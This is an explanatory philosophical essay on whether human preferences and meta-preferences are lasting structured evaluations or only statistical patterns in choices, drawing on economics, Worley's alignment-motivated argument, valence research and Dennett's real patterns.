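# Whether human preferences have higher-order structure or are only statistical patterns in momentary choices

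## What is being asked: choices, preferences and preferences about preferences

A preference is a comparative attitude. Someone who prefers tea to coffee considers tea more desirable, or more worth choosing. Economists explain and predict what people buy by attributing preferences to them, and they usually judge a policy's effect on a person by that person's own preferences. Some moral philosophers hold that only the satisfaction of preferences is valuable in itself. These uses are simplest if each person's preferences are fairly stable and consistent with one another, but a good deal of evidence suggests that they often are not. A person offered the same two things on two occasions may choose differently, and rewording the offer can be enough to change her choice.

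People also have preferences about their preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish she did not want it. Philosophers call this wish a second-order or higher-order preference, also commonly known as a meta-preference. Such wishes suggest that a person's preferences have layers, and that she judges some of them by others. Whether these layers exist is disputed, because one can also read everything a person chooses, and everything she says about her choices, as a series of momentary decisions in which an observer picks out patterns.

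In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without referring to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists have largely not gone that far, but philosophers and economists still disagree about whether preferences precede and cause choices or merely represent patterns in those choices.

### Choices, orderings and numbers

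Mara, an invented person, picks an apple from the fruit bowl on some days and an orange on others. She also smokes, and wishes she did not want to smoke.

Each time Mara reaches into the bowl, she makes a choice by selecting one of the available options. The moment when she chooses is a decision point. Its context is everything about that moment other than the options themselves, including the wording of any question she is asked, the order in which she sees the fruit, her mood, what she ate yesterday and what else is in the bowl.

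A preference ordering is a complete and transitive ranking of options. The economists Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, suggest thinking of it as a person's answers to a questionnaire. For every pair of options, she says that she prefers one, prefers the other, or finds them equally desirable. The ranking is complete if she has an answer for every pair. It is transitive if her answers are consistent, so that if she ranks apples above oranges and oranges above pears, she also ranks apples above pears.

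Neither condition is trivial. On completeness, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) asks whether a person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. The answer depends largely on what a preference is taken to be. If preferences are dispositions to choose, completeness follows automatically, since a person made to choose will always choose something. But completeness can fail if preferences are judgements, because she may not have formed a judgement about how the two options compare.

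People's stated preferences often violate transitivity. In an online questionnaire, Osborne and Rubinstein asked people to compare nine holiday packages in all 36 possible pairs. Of roughly 1,300 responses, only 15% contained no violation of transitivity, and the median respondent gave inconsistent answers on six of the 84 possible sets of three packages. Two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris, with the price, hotel and food rating listed in a different order. Almost everyone rated these two as equally good when comparing them directly, yet a quarter of respondents violated transitivity when a third Paris weekend was included, because they ranked it differently against the two descriptions. The questionnaire's designers say it was long and tiring, so the figures probably overstate how inconsistent people are over two or three options they care about, but they do show that small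 changes in context can affect choices.

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers going to preferred options and equal numbers to ties. For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that every such ranking has a utility function by constructing one. The lowest-ranked option and any tied with it get the number 1, the lowest of those remaining get 2, and so on until every option has a number. If Mara ranks apples above oranges and oranges above pears, then pears get 1, oranges 2 and apples 3. Completeness guarantees that every pair of options can be compared, and transitivity then guarantees that each stage has a lowest option. Conversely, any two numbers can be compared and their order is transitive, so any ranking that a utility function represents must also be complete and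 transitive.

The numbers represent only the order of the preferences. Mara's ranking of the three fruits could be represented by −17, −1 and 5 as well as by 1, 2 and 3, and the larger gaps would not mean stronger preferences. Measuring strength of preference requires further assumptions, usually about how people choose between gambles.

Now suppose that Mara prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, and pears to apples. The sorting cannot begin, because each fruit beats one of the others and so none is lowest. Nor could any other method succeed. Writing *u* for the utility function, her preferences would require

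*u*(apple) > *u*(orange) > *u*(pear) > *u*(apple),

which makes the number for apples greater than itself.

A cycle of this kind can arise even when someone chooses carefully. Suppose Mara judges fruit by sweetness, price and ease of eating, and chooses between any two fruits by picking the one that is better on at least two of these criteria. From best to worst, she ranks them apple, orange, pear on sweetness; orange, pear, apple on price; and pear, apple, orange on ease of eating. Each ranking is consistent, yet she picks apples over oranges for sweetness and ease, oranges over pears for sweetness and price, and pears over apples for price and ease. This is the Condorcet paradox, better known from elections, arising in one person's choices.

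Optimising a utility function means picking an available option to which the function gives the highest number. If Mara's preferences run in a circle, no utility function represents them, and no fruit is her best choice from a bowl of all three, because whichever she takes, she prefers another. To say that a person maximises utility is only to say that she goes as far up her ranking as she thinks she can. The philosopher of economics Hausman (2023) points out in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that utility is not a special good that people seek or accumulate.

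A fixed ranking can't describe a person who wavers, so we also need the choice probability P(A,B), which is how often someone picks A over B when the same choice recurs. Someone who always followed a single strict ranking would have choice probabilities of only 1 and 0. Real people often fall somewhere in between, and where they fall depends on what counts as the same choice. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, gives the example of a person who prefers apples during the week and oranges at weekends. If Mara is like that and chooses once a day, P(apple, orange) is 5/7, or about 0.71, over the whole week, but 1 on weekdays and 0 at weekends. An observer who didn't know what day it was would see an unreliable liking for apples, while one who did would see perfect regularity. Armstrong also describes a variant in which the person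 gets bored, and wants oranges if and only if she has been eating apples all week. To see the regularity in that case, the observer would need a record of her meals.

### Two accounts of Mara

On the statistical view, preferences and meta-preferences are only regularities in decisions. Something in Mara causes each decision, such as hunger, habit, the look of the fruit or her whole past. "Mara prefers apples" summarises how her decisions tend to turn out, just as "April is wet" summarises the weather over many days. The summary may be accurate and useful for prediction, but it does not name a further thing inside her that produced the choices. Gordon Worley, who writes about building AI systems that respect human values, uses this view to argue that preferences come after decisions.

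The view that preferences are statistical patterns in choices is attractive for two reasons. It allows Mara's choices to vary from day to day, since a tendency need not be uniform, and it doesn't require her to have a ranking of everything she might ever face. The view resembles Samuelson's proposal but assumes less. Economists who infer preferences from choices generally hope to recover an ordering, whereas a pattern in choices can take any form, including cycles.

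On the structural view, Mara has lasting evaluations, including some about her own preferences, and these are organised enough to guide her choices and sometimes to correct them. Hausman defends a similar view, in which preferences are mental states that rank alternatives in light of everything the person considers relevant, and cause choices only in combination with beliefs. One of his better arguments is that a choice can reflect a mistaken belief. Suppose Mara takes an orange because she wrongly thinks the apples are finished. A list of her choices would show that she took an orange when an apple was available, but it would be odd to conclude that her taste had changed. Osborne and Rubinstein also treat preferences as attitudes that people have "outside the context of any choice". A person can prefer one painting to another in a museum she will never visit, or have views about what she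 would have done 3,000 years ago.

Someone can hold the structural view without believing that people's preferences are perfectly orderly. Hausman lists completeness and transitivity among the assumptions economists make about preferences, along with others that usually go unstated, such as that preferences are stable for a while and do not shift with context. He regards them all as idealisations. Ranking every complex alternative one might face would be, in his words, "a remarkable intellectual achievement", and he denies that anyone manages it, but he says that incomplete preferences are still preferences. People on both sides therefore accept that there is some disorder in Mara's choices. They disagree on three points about what lies behind it.

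#### Between decisions

On the structural view, Mara still prefers apples to pears while she is asleep, just as she still knows her own address. Armstrong, in *One-step hypothetical preferences*, observes that very few of a person's preferences are present at any given moment. While he concentrates on explaining an idea, he is not thinking about his political beliefs or his taste in music, but he could bring them to mind at once if asked. He calls such answers "accessible but not accessed".

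A defender of the statistical view can accept the observation but say that what persists through the night is a brain that would give some answer if someone woke Mara and asked, and that the answer might depend on how they woke her. A commenter on Armstrong's essay took this view, doubting that anything in the human mind "actually is a preference". Armstrong expects differently phrased questions to produce contradictory answers, though he thinks the contradictions will be informative and far from random.

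At this point the argument could become one about the meaning of the word "preference". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes functionalism, the view that a preference is whatever plays a certain role in weighing options and moving people to act. A functionalist would call Mara's sleeping disposition a preference if the best theory of her behaviour needs it. That leaves the factual question of whether one fairly stable thing plays that role each time she chooses, or whether she puts together something new each time.

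#### The shape of the pattern

Mara ranks apples above oranges on Friday and oranges above apples on Saturday. Taken at face value, these rankings don't form an ordering, because each fruit is above the other. When the same commenter raised a case like this against Armstrong, the reply was that the preference is conditional. Hausman responds similarly to a case where someone prefers bread to cereal when there is butter, and cereal to bread when there is none. This seems inconsistent unless bread with butter available and bread without it are treated as different options. Hausman thinks the full implication is that people strictly have preferences only between complete states of the world. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one, for example, depends on how much dinner he has eaten, whether he is on a diet and whether the ice cream is likely to drip on his suit.

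Mara's fruit choices fit an ordering if we treat "apple on a weekday" and "apple at a weekend" as separate options. But no two decision points are alike in every detail, so if any detail can be part of an option's description, any series of choices will fit some ordering. The structural view is therefore a definite claim about Mara only if a short and fairly natural list of conditions is enough to make her choices fit an ordering, whereas a defender of the statistical view expects the list to keep growing.

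This is a separate matter from what happens while she sleeps. Mara's choices might be perfectly ordered out of habit alone, with no standing evaluation behind them. If she judges fruit by sweetness, price and ease of eating, she might also keep those three standards for years and still prefer one fruit to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

#### The wish about smoking

Preferring health to cigarettes would be an ordinary preference between two outcomes. Mara's wish not to have the craving is instead a preference about one of her own wants. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this kind of second-order desire central to his account of what a person is.

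Suppose a smoker buys a packet of cigarettes on Monday, throws half of it away on Sunday night, and tells her doctor that she wishes she did not want to smoke. On the statistical view, these are three decisions, the last of which is a decision about what to say. Her "wish" is a pattern in the second and third decisions, just as her craving is a pattern in what she does on days like Monday. The wish has no special authority, and if patterns are weighted by frequency, the craving may well carry more weight.

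On the structural view, this leaves out what matters most. Mara's wish is about her craving, and it gives her grounds to regard Monday's purchase as a failure by her own standards. Some philosophers therefore hold that a preference can be criticized when it conflicts with a second-order one. A tally of packets bought and packets thrown away could not support that criticism, because it would not show whether Mara sides with the buying or the throwing away. One reply is that siding with something also happens at particular moments, and that Mara, asked during a craving, might side with the cigarette.

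Mara's changing taste in fruit is a useful comparison. Armstrong notes that a person can have a meta-preference for following different tastes at different times, and Mara may be quite content that her liking for apples comes and goes. In both cases an observer sees her choices vary from day to day, but she would leave her taste in fruit alone and get rid of the other inconsistency if she could. If that difference in attitude is stable across contexts and changes what she goes on to do, it is hard to dismiss as just one more pattern. If it shifts as easily as her taste in fruit, the structural view has a serious problem in the case where it is most appealing.

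## The argument that preferences are patterns left by decisions

Worley came to the view that preferences follow decisions while working on the practical problem of what people could safely tell a very powerful AI system to pursue. The argument changed as Worley developed it over several online essays. In *Values, Valence, and Alignment* (2019), Worley still hoped to derive a preference ordering from the brain's signals of good and bad. By March 2020, in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, Worley thought that models based on preferences try to describe human values "at the wrong level of abstraction".

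Worley's argument amounts to five premises and a conclusion, though Worley did not number them. An optimiser here is any system that searches for the options that score highest on some target.

1. A process in the person produces each decision, and nobody can separate that process from the moment when it runs or from the history that led up to it.
2. A preference is a probability distribution over decisions, and it comes causally after them.
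3. A meta-preference is a probability distribution over preferences.
4. Such distributions need not meet the conditions that a utility function requires.
5. A powerful optimiser aimed at an approximate summary of a process will fail where the summary and the process come apart.

The conclusion of this argument is that people should not make preferences or meta-preferences the target of a powerful optimiser, and that they need to understand the process that produces decisions if they want the optimiser to serve human values.

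### How the argument works

Worley starts by describing acting as causing events, and deciding as whatever process leads to one action rather than another. Other people can study and model that process, but Worley holds that no simplified version will give the same result in every case unless it is functionally equivalent to the original. This strict claim is close to true by definition, since two processes are functionally equivalent when they give the same results. The more substantial question is how much a simplified version gets wrong. If the day of the week and Mara's recent meals are enough to predict nearly all her fruit choices, the rest of her history adds little to the prediction.

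Worley argues that Mara's preference for apples is only the distribution that an observer finds in her decisions afterwards. The usual view is the reverse, that she takes an apple because she likes apples. Worley infers that nobody can make Mara's preferences more rational by working on them directly. One has to change whatever produces her decisions, and her preferences will change as a result.

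Worley supports the reversal by pointing out that all animals make decisions, however little they know about themselves. This shows that a creature can decide without being aware of any preferences, but a functionalist could still say it has preferences it doesn't notice.

"Probability distribution" is also ambiguous. It could mean a record, such as five apples in seven days. A record does come after the decisions, but it cannot cover a choice that Mara has never faced. It could also mean a tendency, a fact about what she would do if someone held out the bowl. A tendency covers new choices, but it exists before she makes them, because it depends on the present state of whatever produces her decisions. Worley seems to need tendencies. One complaint in the research agenda is that observers of behaviour miss "latent preferences", those that no choice has yet revealed, and Worley hopes to discover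 these in advance by looking earlier in the process. So the claim that preferences come after decisions is most plausible for records, while most of the interest in preferences, including Worley's, is in tendencies.

The definition of a meta-preference is harder to apply. Suppose that in three weeks out of four Mara accepts 90% of the cigarettes people offer her, and in the fourth week only 20%. Each percentage is a preference in Worley's sense, and the split between the two kinds of week is a distribution over preferences. If she gets the same number of offers every week, she accepts

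0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725

of them, or about 73%. Someone who accepted 72.5% every week would have the same total, so an observer has to group her decisions by week to find the second level. But even the grouped record leaves out her wish not to want cigarettes. A contented smoker who cuts down one week in four to save money could produce exactly the same numbers.

Worley also mentions decisions about decisions, which suggests a better reading, because the choices involved are at least about the right subject. On this reading, Mara's meta-preference is a pattern in her choices about her own smoking, such as throwing away half a packet or asking a doctor for help.

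The fourth premise contrasts distributions with orderings. An ordering has to be complete and transitive, whereas the probabilities in a distribution only have to add up to 1. Mara might choose apples over oranges 90% of the time, oranges over pears 90% of the time, and pears over apples 90% of the time. Each pair gives a valid distribution, but no utility function can represent the ranking an observer would infer from all three. Worley sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to use preferences. People who state a general preference, such as liking cake better than cookies, can easily violate transitivity. Limiting the statement to this precise moment avoids the violation but makes it a poor guide to what the person would want in a new situation.

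The premise is true but weak, because distributions need not violate the conditions either. Mara's choice probabilities, for example, might fit an ordering very well. To establish a real obstacle, Worley has to add that people's distributions do violate the conditions, in ways that a short list of circumstances can't repair.

The final premise concerns Goodhart effects, in which a measure stops tracking what it measured once someone optimizes hard for it. Suppose a greengrocer summarizes Mara's choices as a taste for sweet fruit. This works well for ordinary shopping, but a machine that could breed any fruit and searched for the sweetest one might offer her something she could not swallow. Worley expects the same problem with any summary of human preferences, whether it is based on what people say or what they do. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that Worley was asserting this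 more than arguing for it.

This warning doesn't depend on the claim about causal order. Even if preferences do generate decisions, as is usually assumed, an observer would have only an estimate of them, and a strong enough optimiser could still exploit the errors in that estimate. Nor does the warning depend on any failure of transitivity, since someone can misjudge a consistent ranking. The causal claim adds a reason to think that better estimates of preferences will not be enough, because the thing worth estimating comes earlier in the causal chain. People can also doubt that preferences are the right target without accepting the causal claim. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values, and describes conceptual and technical alternatives.

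### Preferences that people notice

In the research agenda, Worley adds that the claim about causal order is "not 100% true", because people can observe their preferences, and what they observe can influence later decisions. If Mara notices that she usually takes an apple, she may start to think of herself as an apple person and stop buying oranges. Worley suspects that knowing one's preferences feels like knowing what produces one's decisions. That would explain why the usual picture comes so naturally to people, and it might also help explain how some of their decisions settle into a stable pattern.

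In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong proposed asking people new questions, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe of them. A reader, Avturchin, wondered whether a person might answer at random, then find reasons why the answer had to be right and stick to it for consistency. This case fits the argument well because the decision would come before the preference. But the resulting preference would then help produce later decisions.

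Worley's allowance is therefore quite large, at least for human beings, who notice a good deal about themselves. It matters most for meta-preferences. Mara can't wish to be rid of a craving that she has never noticed, and if the wish leads her to throw the packet away, it does what defenders of the structural view say a meta-preference does. Worley can answer that she would still have made decisions of some kind without the wish. That is true, but the wish helps explain the decision she did make, just as a map helps explain the route of a walker who had one, even though the walker would have ended up somewhere without it.

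### Whether this is revealed preference under another name

Economists call the preferences they infer from a person's choices revealed preferences. Worley also identifies preferences with patterns in choices, and concedes that this is partly a new name for the same idea, but argues that the renaming separates two things economists treat as one.

Someone who infers that Mara prefers apples usually then treats the preference as the reason she took them and expects it to hold in new settings. Worley would use the preference only to describe her choices, not to explain them. One reason is that people want preferences both to describe what humans actually do and to obey rules that make the mathematics work. If preferences are only descriptions, they can be as untidy as the choices, and people can argue separately about which rules a decision-maker ought to follow.

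The other motive is that choices alone don't show what someone was trying to do, as when Mara takes an orange because she wrongly thinks the apples are finished. Many combinations of aims and mistakes fit the same behaviour, so an observer has to make assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Worley calls these normative assumptions. Worley thinks that asking people about their preferences doesn't solve the problem, because what they say predicts their behaviour rather badly.

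This is a fair answer to the charge of renaming, because it changes what a researcher would study. It is less effective against Hausman, who already treats preferences as mental states and could agree that a pattern in choices does not cause those choices. Worley grants that there might be a case for calling the decision-making process itself "preferences", but thinks the label would confuse more than it helped. The two sides are then partly arguing about a word. They still disagree about whether the process includes lasting evaluations of the kind Hausman describes, or something quite different.

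### Valence as the source of decisions

Worley's best guess is that valence drives decisions. Valence is the good or bad quality of a feeling, positive in pleasure and negative in fear. Worley takes most of the evidence from the philosopher Peter Carruthers, whose 2018 article *Valence and Value* argues that valence is a single natural kind in the mind.

Carruthers cites research suggesting that a single network of brain regions handles every sort of valence. The painkiller acetaminophen (Tylenol) blunts physical pain, grief and other social suffering, and also pleasure. People can even experience a moderate pain as pleasant if they expected a worse one. On this account, valence works as a common currency. When someone imagines her options, her brain adds up the good and bad in each, which lets her compare things that seem to have nothing in common.

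Worley and Carruthers disagree about how valence relates to value. Carruthers thinks that valence represents value, in something like the way an infant's rough sense of number can represent thirty dots on a screen without the infant having a concept of thirty. Worley objects that this explains something simple in terms of something more complicated. On Worley's "constructive account", the brain builds values out of valence signals, and what we call our values are the experience of the brain adding those signals up. Worley presents this account as a sketch and a bet on what neuroscience will find.

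The 2019 essay also contains a formal model, which is easy to follow in Mara's case. Let *s* be a state of the world as she perceives it. Various systems in her brain, which Worley compares to control systems such as thermostats, each respond to *s* with a number, *v*₁(*s*), *v*₂(*s*) and so on up to *v*ₙ(*s*). A further function *F* combines these into one overall valence:

*V*(*s*) = *F*(*v*₁(*s*), *v*₂(*s*), …, *v*ₙ(*s*)).

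Mara prefers state *s* to state *t* if *V*(*s*) is greater than *V*(*t*). Suppose *F* is a sum. If an apple gives +3 for taste and needs no peeling, it scores 3. If an orange gives +4 for taste and −2 for peeling, it scores 2, so she prefers the apple.

This model is hard to reconcile with the argument that preferences lack structure. *V* gives every perceived state a number, so it is a utility function, and the ordering it produces is complete and free of cycles. Mara's choices could run in a circle when she judged fruit on three separate criteria, but they can't if her brain combines everything into a single value, as long as *V* stays the same. Any inconsistency must then come from changes in *V* from moment to moment, changes in how she perceives the options, or decisions that don't follow valence.

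Worley saw part of this difficulty, and was unsure whether the complete ordering was a strength of the model or a fault. No finite brain could rank every possible state of the world, and the world changes while the brain tries. The model also covers only a slice of time. Worley suggested that this limit might not be a defect, because there might be no persistent values, only a habit of reading them into past decisions. In the same essay, Worley accepted that Armstrong's conditional preferences deal with most of the apparent failures of ordering. So in 2019 Worley had little objection to orderings themselves, and mainly doubted whether any ordering lasts.

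A commenter on that essay raised a good objection to identifying values with valence. People given a button that pumps heroin into their brains might come to behave as if they wanted heroin, and people brought up on an even stronger drug would probably want little else. Yet most of us, as we are now, don't want to be drugged to maximise a signal in our brains. The commenter concluded that valence trains people but is not what they aim at. The preferences they learn, such as refusing the heroin, are fully their own even though they don't maximise valence.

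Worley replied that researchers who can see how neurons produce behaviour will need weaker assumptions than those who watch from outside. That may well be right, but it concerns how to find out what people value, and does not rebut the commenter's claim that what they value is something other than valence. A passage that Worley quotes from Carruthers also gives the commenter some support. Carruthers suspects that valence is the ultimate source of people's goals, but he says that a goal, once adopted, can lead to behaviour without any backing from feeling, and that goals and intentions belong to a different brain network. A goal that someone keeps and acts on in this way looks rather like the lasting evaluation that the structural view requires.

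Other writers have since been drawn to the idea. In *Valence & Normativity*, Steven Byrnes (2023) calls valence "the very substance out of which all normativity is built", but denies that understanding valence would mean understanding everything about values. In *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) recast goals and values in terms of "affective taxis", where "taxis" is the biological term for an organism's movement towards or away from something. They draw on evolutionary and computational neuroscience to explain how valence emerges.

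### Levels of description

The commenter on Armstrong's essay who doubted that anything in the mind "actually is a preference" argued that preferences are "reifications of a pattern of action", meaning that we treat a pattern as a thing. The commenter was worried by how easy it had been to invent the case of the apple and the orange, and then to rescue Armstrong's formal rules from it by adding a condition nobody had mentioned. If people overlook something so basic about their taste in fruit, the commenter asked, what else might they overlook when they build an AI system on such a model? The commenter agreed that conditional preferences remove many violations of the rules, but did not count this in favour of the theory.

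The best reply to this argument came from Charlie Steiner, in a comment on Worley's research agenda. Steiner pointed out that decisions are no more basic than preferences in the relevant sense, because both are patterns that we find by choosing a certain level of description. When Mara's hand closes on an apple, a purely physical description contains only a sequence of events. To call what happened a decision, we have to suppose that she could have taken the orange instead, and "could have" belongs to the way we describe agents. We use preferences to model decisions at a slightly higher level.

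If that is right, it is a mistake to ask whether preferences come before decisions or after them. The people in line at a bakery make up the queue rather than causing it to appear afterwards, but the queue can still explain why a passer-by decides to go elsewhere. In the same way, many particular choices could make up Mara's preference for apples, and the preference could still explain why she walks past the orange stall.

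Steiner's approach also covers the preferences that people notice, which Worley had treated as an exception. A brain that can reflect on itself computes the higher-level model as part of its lower-level workings. Mara's brain includes a rough model of Mara as someone who likes apples, and that model has effects like anything else in her brain. Steiner agreed that the brain plausibly uses a single currency for most of its decisions, but denied that this currency is what we mean by human values. Steiner thought that what an AI system should learn is at the higher level, where preferences are.

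Worley accepted that Steiner was probably right about causal order, and admitted perhaps overclaiming while trying to show what was wrong with preference models. Worley had no specific answer to the point that decisions depend on a level of description, saying only that the model was a first pass and still vague in places. Worley conceded less on valence, replying that what happens at the higher level is meaningful but not sufficient, and that researchers also need to know how neurons give rise to what we recognise as value.

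Conceding that decisions are also patterns removes one reason for taking preferences less seriously than decisions. If nothing in the brain is a preference because preferences are only patterns, then nothing in the brain is a decision either. Preferences may still be regularities in decisions, and those regularities may still be too disorderly to serve as a target. But to show that talk of preferences misleads us, a defender of the statistical view has to show that preferences are poor patterns, which shift with small changes of context or fail to predict what people do next.

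### Which premises are open to test

Two of the premises are largely definitions. No experiment could show whether a preference is a distribution over decisions, or whether a meta-preference is a distribution over preferences. We can only ask whether the definitions match what people mean by the words, and Mara's wish about smoking is the difficult case. The claim about causal order is also conceptual, since Worley and Steiner could agree on every fact about Mara's brain and still describe the order differently.

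The claim that distributions need not obey the axioms is mathematically correct. An experimenter can test whether people's choices do violate them, and by how much, by offering someone the same pairs of options many times and comparing the resulting choice probabilities. The core of the premise about history and circumstance can also be tested, by changing the wording or the setting and seeing how many choices change.

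Whether valence drives decisions is also an empirical question, but the evidence has to come from neuroscience as well as behaviour. The premise about powerful optimisers is partly mathematical and partly empirical. One can prove things about a measure and a target after specifying how they differ. But it is an empirical question how far a given summary of Mara departs from what she cares about, and how strongly a given machine would exploit the difference.

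## Whether a preference exists between one decision and the next

Worley's first two premises tie preferences closely to the moments when people decide. If those premises are right, then while Mara sleeps, the word "preference" can refer only to her past choices and the brain that will produce more of them. Philosophers of economics have long debated a similar question, because economists who predict what shoppers will buy need to know what they are attributing to the shoppers. That debate has produced three definitions of preference.

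### Choices, evaluations and dispositions

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends a modern form of revealed preference. She defines preferring A to B as choosing A over B when faced with the choice, or being disposed to do so. An economist who says Mara prefers A to B therefore describes her behaviour and makes no claim about her mind. Thoma favours this definition mainly because it ignores how a choice comes about, so it can cover choices made from habit, impulse or duty as well as after long thought. It can also cover some of the behaviour of rats and pigeons, which the same mathematics fits.

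Hausman defines a preference as a total subjective comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks one alternative against another, and subjective because it ranks them as the person understands them, mistakes included. It is total because everything that affects the person's choice, apart from beliefs and limits on what the person can do, does so through the ranking. If Mara turns down cheap oranges because she disapproves of the grower, her disapproval is already part of her preference, so the two do not compete. Hausman's definition does not require a preference to last. It may rest on a whim, and the person may abandon it after thinking again. One can therefore agree with him that preferences are mental states and still doubt that they last.

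Guala (2019) argues in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* that a preference is a disposition. A system has a disposition to do B in circumstances C if it has causal properties that make it do B when C occurs. Salt, for example, is soluble because it will dissolve in water, and people knew it was soluble long before they knew any chemistry. For a preference, the circumstances include the chooser's beliefs.

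Guala leaves open what the causal properties are, and they can change while the disposition stays the same. In one of his examples, Tony falls ill after eating pepperoni pizza. The next time someone offers him one, he refuses on a gut feeling. The time after that, he remembers the illness and decides against it, and by the third occasion refusing has become a habit. Worley's first premise is true of these mechanisms, because each belongs to its own moment and history. But someone who knew that Tony avoids pepperoni could have predicted the third refusal without knowing the mechanism behind it.

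The same looseness lets Guala attribute preferences to university committees, and to hermit crabs, which leave a good shell less readily than a poor one when experimenters give them electric shocks. Hausman has accepted this point and now limits his own account to human beings. Functionalists would say that Guala's dispositions are mental states anyway. Dietrich and List (2016) argue in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that the mental states in economic theories are as real as electrons and other unobservable things in physics.

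### Four hard cases

Each of these philosophers can say that Mara still has her preference while she is asleep. Guala can treat it as a disposition, like the solubility of salt in a cupboard, and Hausman can say that she has evaluations she isn't thinking about. Thoma can say that Mara would take the apple if someone woke her and held out the bowl. Hausman points out that this is only a prediction, and that it relies on a tendency Mara already has. He thinks a tendency that depends on a belief is already a mental preference. Guala would accept the tendency without insisting that it must always be mental.

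Defining preferences by past choices also causes problems when a person has never faced the choice in question. Hausman has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferring toast means having chosen it over bran flakes, then he doesn't prefer it. If it means never having chosen bran flakes when toast was available, then he does, but by the same reasoning he also prefers bran flakes to toast. Using hypothetical choices instead avoids this problem but requires accepting the tendency just described. People also have preferences about things they can't choose. A voter can want one candidate to win although she controls only her own vote. Her past votes help predict her next one only because they are evidence of what she thinks about policies and politicians.

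False beliefs, like Mara's about the missing apples, are the traditional objection to revealed preference. In Guala's example, Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but goes to Bella Napoli because he wrongly thinks Vesuvio is closed. Vincent also goes to Bella Napoli, but because he likes it better. Thoma (2020) replies in *In defence of revealed preference theory* by accepting what she calls a limited mentalism, in which economists may use people's beliefs to describe the options while still treating the preference itself as a matter of choice. On this view, Tony was choosing among the restaurants he believed to be open, so his choice reveals nothing about how he ranks Vesuvio.

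Hausman answers that we can then no longer say that Tony and Vincent made the same choice, or tell what either of them chose by watching where he went. Beck's reply in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024) is more damaging. Thoma requires the description of an option to fit what the person believes about it and to include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the person's choice. Beck asks why those features matter and others don't. The obvious explanation is that they are the ones the person cares about. If so, Thoma's conditions rely on information about people's motives without calling it that. Thoma could say that an economist can discover which features matter by varying them and watching what the person chooses, with no theory of why they matter. That is a reasonable way to do economics, but the economist still discovers that the person is sensitive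 to certain features, and was sensitive to them before the test began.

The remaining case is a translator whose friend asks her at dinner for every Portuguese word she knows for kinds of rain. She gives up after three. The next morning she comes to a rainy scene in a novel and immediately thinks of a fourth, which she clearly knew at dinner. She is just as quick to translate sentences in the novel that nobody had written before. Her English versions of those sentences did not exist beforehand, but she made them from vocabulary and grammar she already knew. A prompt can bring out something she had stored or cause her to make something new from it, and a listener might not be able to tell which happened.

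Many preferences could be like the new sentences. In Thoma's example, her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, and explains that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for a meeting. A consistent ranking that fits both mornings would have to include far more detailed outcomes, such as drinking tea before an important meeting when there is plenty of tea left and she isn't late. Thoma doubts that people have attitudes towards such outcomes. On an ordinary morning she is half asleep and thinks only of delicious coffee. She would have made tea if there had been a meeting, but that doesn't mean she had already compared the two detailed outcomes.

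Psychologists have described mechanisms that would work this way. Thoma cites decision field theory, in which a person considers one aspect of her options at a time. As her attention moves, partly at random, from taste to price to convenience, each aspect adds to a running total, and she chooses when the total passes a threshold. She may stop before considering everything that could have mattered to her. Thoma adds that evolution and learning could make such choices fairly consistent without her ever weighing everything together.

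This is a serious problem for the idea that people keep complete rankings in their heads, but it gives the statistical view only limited support. Thoma thinks it undeniable that her coffee drinker has broader attitudes, such as liking coffee more than tea and not wanting to be nervous in meetings. These attitudes are mental, the drinker can bring them to mind, and they explain what she does. Thoma disagrees with Hausman about whether people combine such attitudes into a detailed preference before they choose. She would also disagree with a follower of Worley who said that no evaluative attitudes exist between decisions.

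Beck thinks economists could call the whole mechanism the preference, including the parts that are inactive on mornings without a meeting. Suppose an observer sees the coffee drinker only on mornings without a meeting and assigns her a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. The function accurately summarizes her choices so far, but it misdescribes her because it rules out the mechanism she actually has. On Beck's view, attributing a preference to someone is one way of explaining their choices, because it narrows down the kinds of process that could be producing them.

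### Whether a pattern can be real

A preference could be only a pattern and still be real, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991). The paper includes six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A computer program drew the same five black bars in every picture and then added random errors, more in some pictures than in others. Listing each dot as black or white takes 900 bits. A nearly clean picture can be sent exactly in a shorter message that describes the bars and then lists the exceptions. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. The noisiest picture has so many exceptions that describing it this way is no shorter than listing every dot, even though the program started from bars.

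The test works equally well on fruit. Suppose Mara takes one piece a day for 52 weeks, always an apple on weekdays and an orange at weekends. A full list needs 364 bits, one for each day. An observer who knows only that she takes apples five days in seven can do a little better, because an uneven mixture is slightly easier to compress. The cost per day is

−(5/7) log₂(5/7) − (2/7) log₂(2/7) ≈ 0.863 bits,

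or about 314 bits for the year. An observer who notices the weekends needs one short rule. If Mara broke the rule on ten days, naming each of those days would take nine bits, so the description would come to 90 bits plus the rule, still far below 364. But if every lapse needed a condition of its own, the list of conditions would soon grow as long as the record. This gives a more exact form to the requirement that a short and natural list of conditions should make her choices fit an ordering. The conditions have to cost less to state than they save.

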